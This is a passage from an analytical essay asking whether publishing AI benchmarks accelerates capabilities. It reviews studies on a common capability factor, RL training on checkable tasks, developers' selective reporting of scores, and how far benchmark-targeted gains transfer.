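The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. (This *D* is unrelated to directional influence.) A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

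A single number per model fits the benchmark scores rather well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

The curve also shows that little can be inferred from fast saturation, because a test can go from hard to nearly saturated between two models without anyone having given it special attention. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and that of GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score σ(−1.2), or 23%, and GPT-5 should score σ(1.95), or 88%.

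The method assumes a single scale, but the researchers say that one number cannot fully describe a model. Their 1,324 scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models do better than predicted there. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that mix text and images. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found a second dimension in much the same data, strong coding combined with poor vision and mathematics, and called it "Claudiness".

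Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested the idea of a single dimension of capability. The data come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The company evaluates every model itself under the same conditions. Zhu's main sample has 96 configurations, each a model with one setting for how much it reasons, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated.

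Zhu then used factor analysis, which estimates a few unobserved quantities that could explain such correlations. In a model with three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share.

Some of that is due to release dates. Newer models are better at most things, so two unrelated skills will correlate across several years of releases, much as shoe size and vocabulary do among children of different ages. To remove this effect, Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from release dates and repeated the analysis on the variation the dates didn't explain. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%. If that estimate is right, models released at the same time also differ mainly along one dimension.

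There are several reasons not to lean on the exact figures:

- The 95% interval for the drop of 14.9 points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop at all.
- No statistical criterion selects three factors. The rule that Zhu fixed in advance selects one, and the first factor's share would then be 100% by construction.
- With one row per model instead of one per setting, the share starts at 90.2% and falls by 24.1 points.
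- For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, three factors predicted the scores slightly better than a simple average of the other benchmarks did (R² of 0.81 against 0.77). With tree-based prediction methods the advantage reversed.

Both studies support the claim that scores move together, but neither can divide general progress into *G*₀, *D* and *I*. Adjusting for release date does not separate them, because the date stands in for everything that changed over time, including better algorithms, more data, any investment that leaderboards attracted and any general training that popular benchmarks inspired. A strong common factor would also appear if every company trained its models on the same fashionable kinds of task.

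### From labelled examples to automatic checks

Applying the 2018 case to today raises separate problems, because benchmarks now give developers different things. GLUE supplied labelled training examples, but many current benchmarks have no suitable training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) cites MMLU, which tests general knowledge but has training data focused on reading comprehension. A training set for specialised tests, such as those of clinical decision-making, would need expensive annotation by experts. These newer benchmarks therefore provide less usable training data than SQuAD did.

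However, developers now heavily use reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a task many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. For a software repair, the program might check whether the repaired code passes its tests. The developer needs tasks and a checker but no worked answers.

This changes what developers can gain from a published test. A label in MNLI helps with one pair of sentences, but developers can use a well-designed checkable task as a pattern for making thousands more, even if the benchmark's builders keep every test item secret.

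Models can also adapt to a test without any training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* introduces a method that uses reinforcement learning at test time to familiarise each model with the task before comparing them. Otherwise, one model may outrank another only because its training included more exposure to that kind of task.

### Who chooses the scores

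GLUE's entrants had little control over what the public saw, because a poor score on any task lowered their published average. Companies now announce their own results and choose which ones to mention.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, the 2025 edition of the mathematics competition AIME, appeared in 46.8% of the releases.

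Selective reporting weakens some of the evidence that benchmark scores move together. If a company leaves out the tests on which its model did not improve, the model will seem to have improved at everything. Zhu's data avoid this bias because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, though someone still had to choose which tests to run.

Even among benchmarks that developers chose to advertise, most were advertised by only one developer, so the typical new benchmark probably has little influence on training. Nearly all developers advertise a few benchmarks in common, but a builder can't easily tell in advance whether theirs will be one of them. Quality doesn't determine how widely a benchmark is advertised. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's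 Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, yet more than 60% of that benchmark's mentions in the sample came after the report.

These counts measure which benchmarks companies publicize, not which ones influence training. Baack and colleagues doubt that the advertised benchmarks reflect everything a company tests internally. A benchmark could affect a model's development without ever appearing in an announcement.

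### Training aimed at current benchmarks

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that "people take inspiration from the evals" (evaluations) when they train models. They want a model to score well when they release it, and they ask what reinforcement learning would help. He added that poor generalisation from such training might explain why models do better on tests than in practical use.

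This comes close to describing directional influence, and Sutskever was in a position to know. But he said only that he thought it happened, partly inadvertently, and he named no company or benchmark in that exchange. His remark is testimony that the mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

Experiments with published models give a more definite result. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compares models optimised for SWE-bench with their base models. The optimised models were much better on SWE-bench, but generally no better on a set of tasks using Django, a framework for building websites, or on LiveCodeBench, another coding test. The researchers also fine-tuned models themselves, each on a single type of coding task. Models trained to repair code got better at it, but showed no consistent gain on other types of task.

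So developers still produce gains that are limited to the benchmark or to tasks close to it, as they did with WNLI. If all current progress were like this, publishing a benchmark would mostly speed up progress on that benchmark, and people concerned about general capabilities would have little reason to worry.

The results in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) point the other way. In agentic coding, a model works through a programming job by running commands and reading their output. After reinforcement learning on such jobs, a model scored higher on all six benchmarks the researchers tried. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the base model already passed two-thirds of the tasks, the score rose by 14.6 percentage points, closing 45% of the gap to a perfect score. On the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, the base model passed none of the 66 tasks and the trained model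 passed five.

Four of the six benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected their training data, and scores on these four rose by 7.6 to 20.0 points. The release of these benchmarks cannot have caused the gains they measured. This is about the best current evidence for the LessWrong commenter's view.

It does not show whether older benchmarks helped produce that gain. The training tasks most resembled those of SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1. For four of the six benchmarks, the program that connected the model to its tools also worked much like the one used in training. Scores still rose by more than 14 points on the other two, where the program differed, so the model had learned more than how to use one particular program.

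The two papers' findings may be compatible, though they appear to conflict. All six benchmarks in the transfer experiment test agentic coding, whereas the SWE-bench models failed to improve on coding tasks of a different type. This sort of training may improve performance across one type of task but help less with other types. MT-DNN is a rough precedent, since training on inference tasks helped it on other inference datasets.

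If that is right, the definition of benchmark-specific engineering is too narrow to cover much of what developers do now. They may train for a whole type of task, which is narrower than general ability but much broader than one test. A fourth version of an established coding benchmark would then give developers little new to aim at, while the first prominent benchmark for a type of work that nobody has yet trained on could give them a good deal. That prediction fits the evidence, but no study here tests it by comparing training before and after a benchmark's release.

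### The effect on investment

The case offers little evidence for or against Dickens's point about investment. The leaderboards of 2018 to 2021 recorded scores but not budgets, so the case can't show whether high scores brought in money. Money was also less of a constraint at the start, when Google could easily afford to pretrain BERT without using a leaderboard to persuade anyone to fund it.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes the investment effect in a simulation of developers, benchmark builders, customers, regulators, news media and funders. The funders respond partly to benchmark scores, and their money lets developers spend more in later rounds. Benchmarks therefore affect progress in the simulation, but only because the researchers built that link into it. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and they note that such questions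 are hard to study empirically because they are about what would have happened otherwise.

Truong and colleagues likewise list attention and investment among the rewards for reaching the top of a leaderboard. That is plausible, but they don't estimate how much money follows a score, or how much of it would have come anyway once customers had tried the product.

Even clear evidence that benchmarks attract investment would not settle whether they speed up AI in the long run. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that more investment in language models now will significantly slow progress later, possibly because early spending uses up improvements that would otherwise arrive in a rush. The essay also accepts that faster work on AI agents can leave less time to react to risks, and its author is ambivalent about the net effect. So someone could agree with Dickens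 that benchmarks attract money but disagree with him about how bad that is.

### Whether developers could do without the benchmark

Much of the dispute depends on whether companies have substitutes for published benchmarks. A published benchmark adds to the feedback a company gets only if the company doesn't already have something as good and wouldn't soon build it.

If safety researchers refused to publish any mathematics benchmarks, developers would still have plenty of substitutes. AIME is a competition for school students that exists for reasons unrelated to AI. It and another mathematics competition, HMMT, are both among the fifteen most popular benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' sample. Companies also build their own tests. In the sample, 43.9% of benchmark authors have industry affiliations, compared with 39.0% who have academic ones, and OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks it had built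 itself.

This supports the LessWrong commenter on large companies and familiar abilities. It is less reassuring about abilities that are hard to test, where the hard part is working out what a good task looks like and how to check the result. Smaller developers may also depend more on public tests. LiveCodeBench ranked first among developers' choices for models with downloadable weights but fourteenth for closed models, though that may just reflect what each group wanted to advertise.

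Truong and colleagues recommend that builders keep a benchmark's questions private to avoid inflated scores, but publish its design, meaning what it measures and the evidence that it does so. They cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older solutions. Hiding the questions is a sensible way to prevent this, and GLUE's builders used a weaker form of it when they withheld the test labels.

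Keeping the questions private does much less to prevent acceleration. A developer who wants to build similar training tasks can learn a lot from the published design without seeing a question. The scores would also remain public, so investors would see as much as before.
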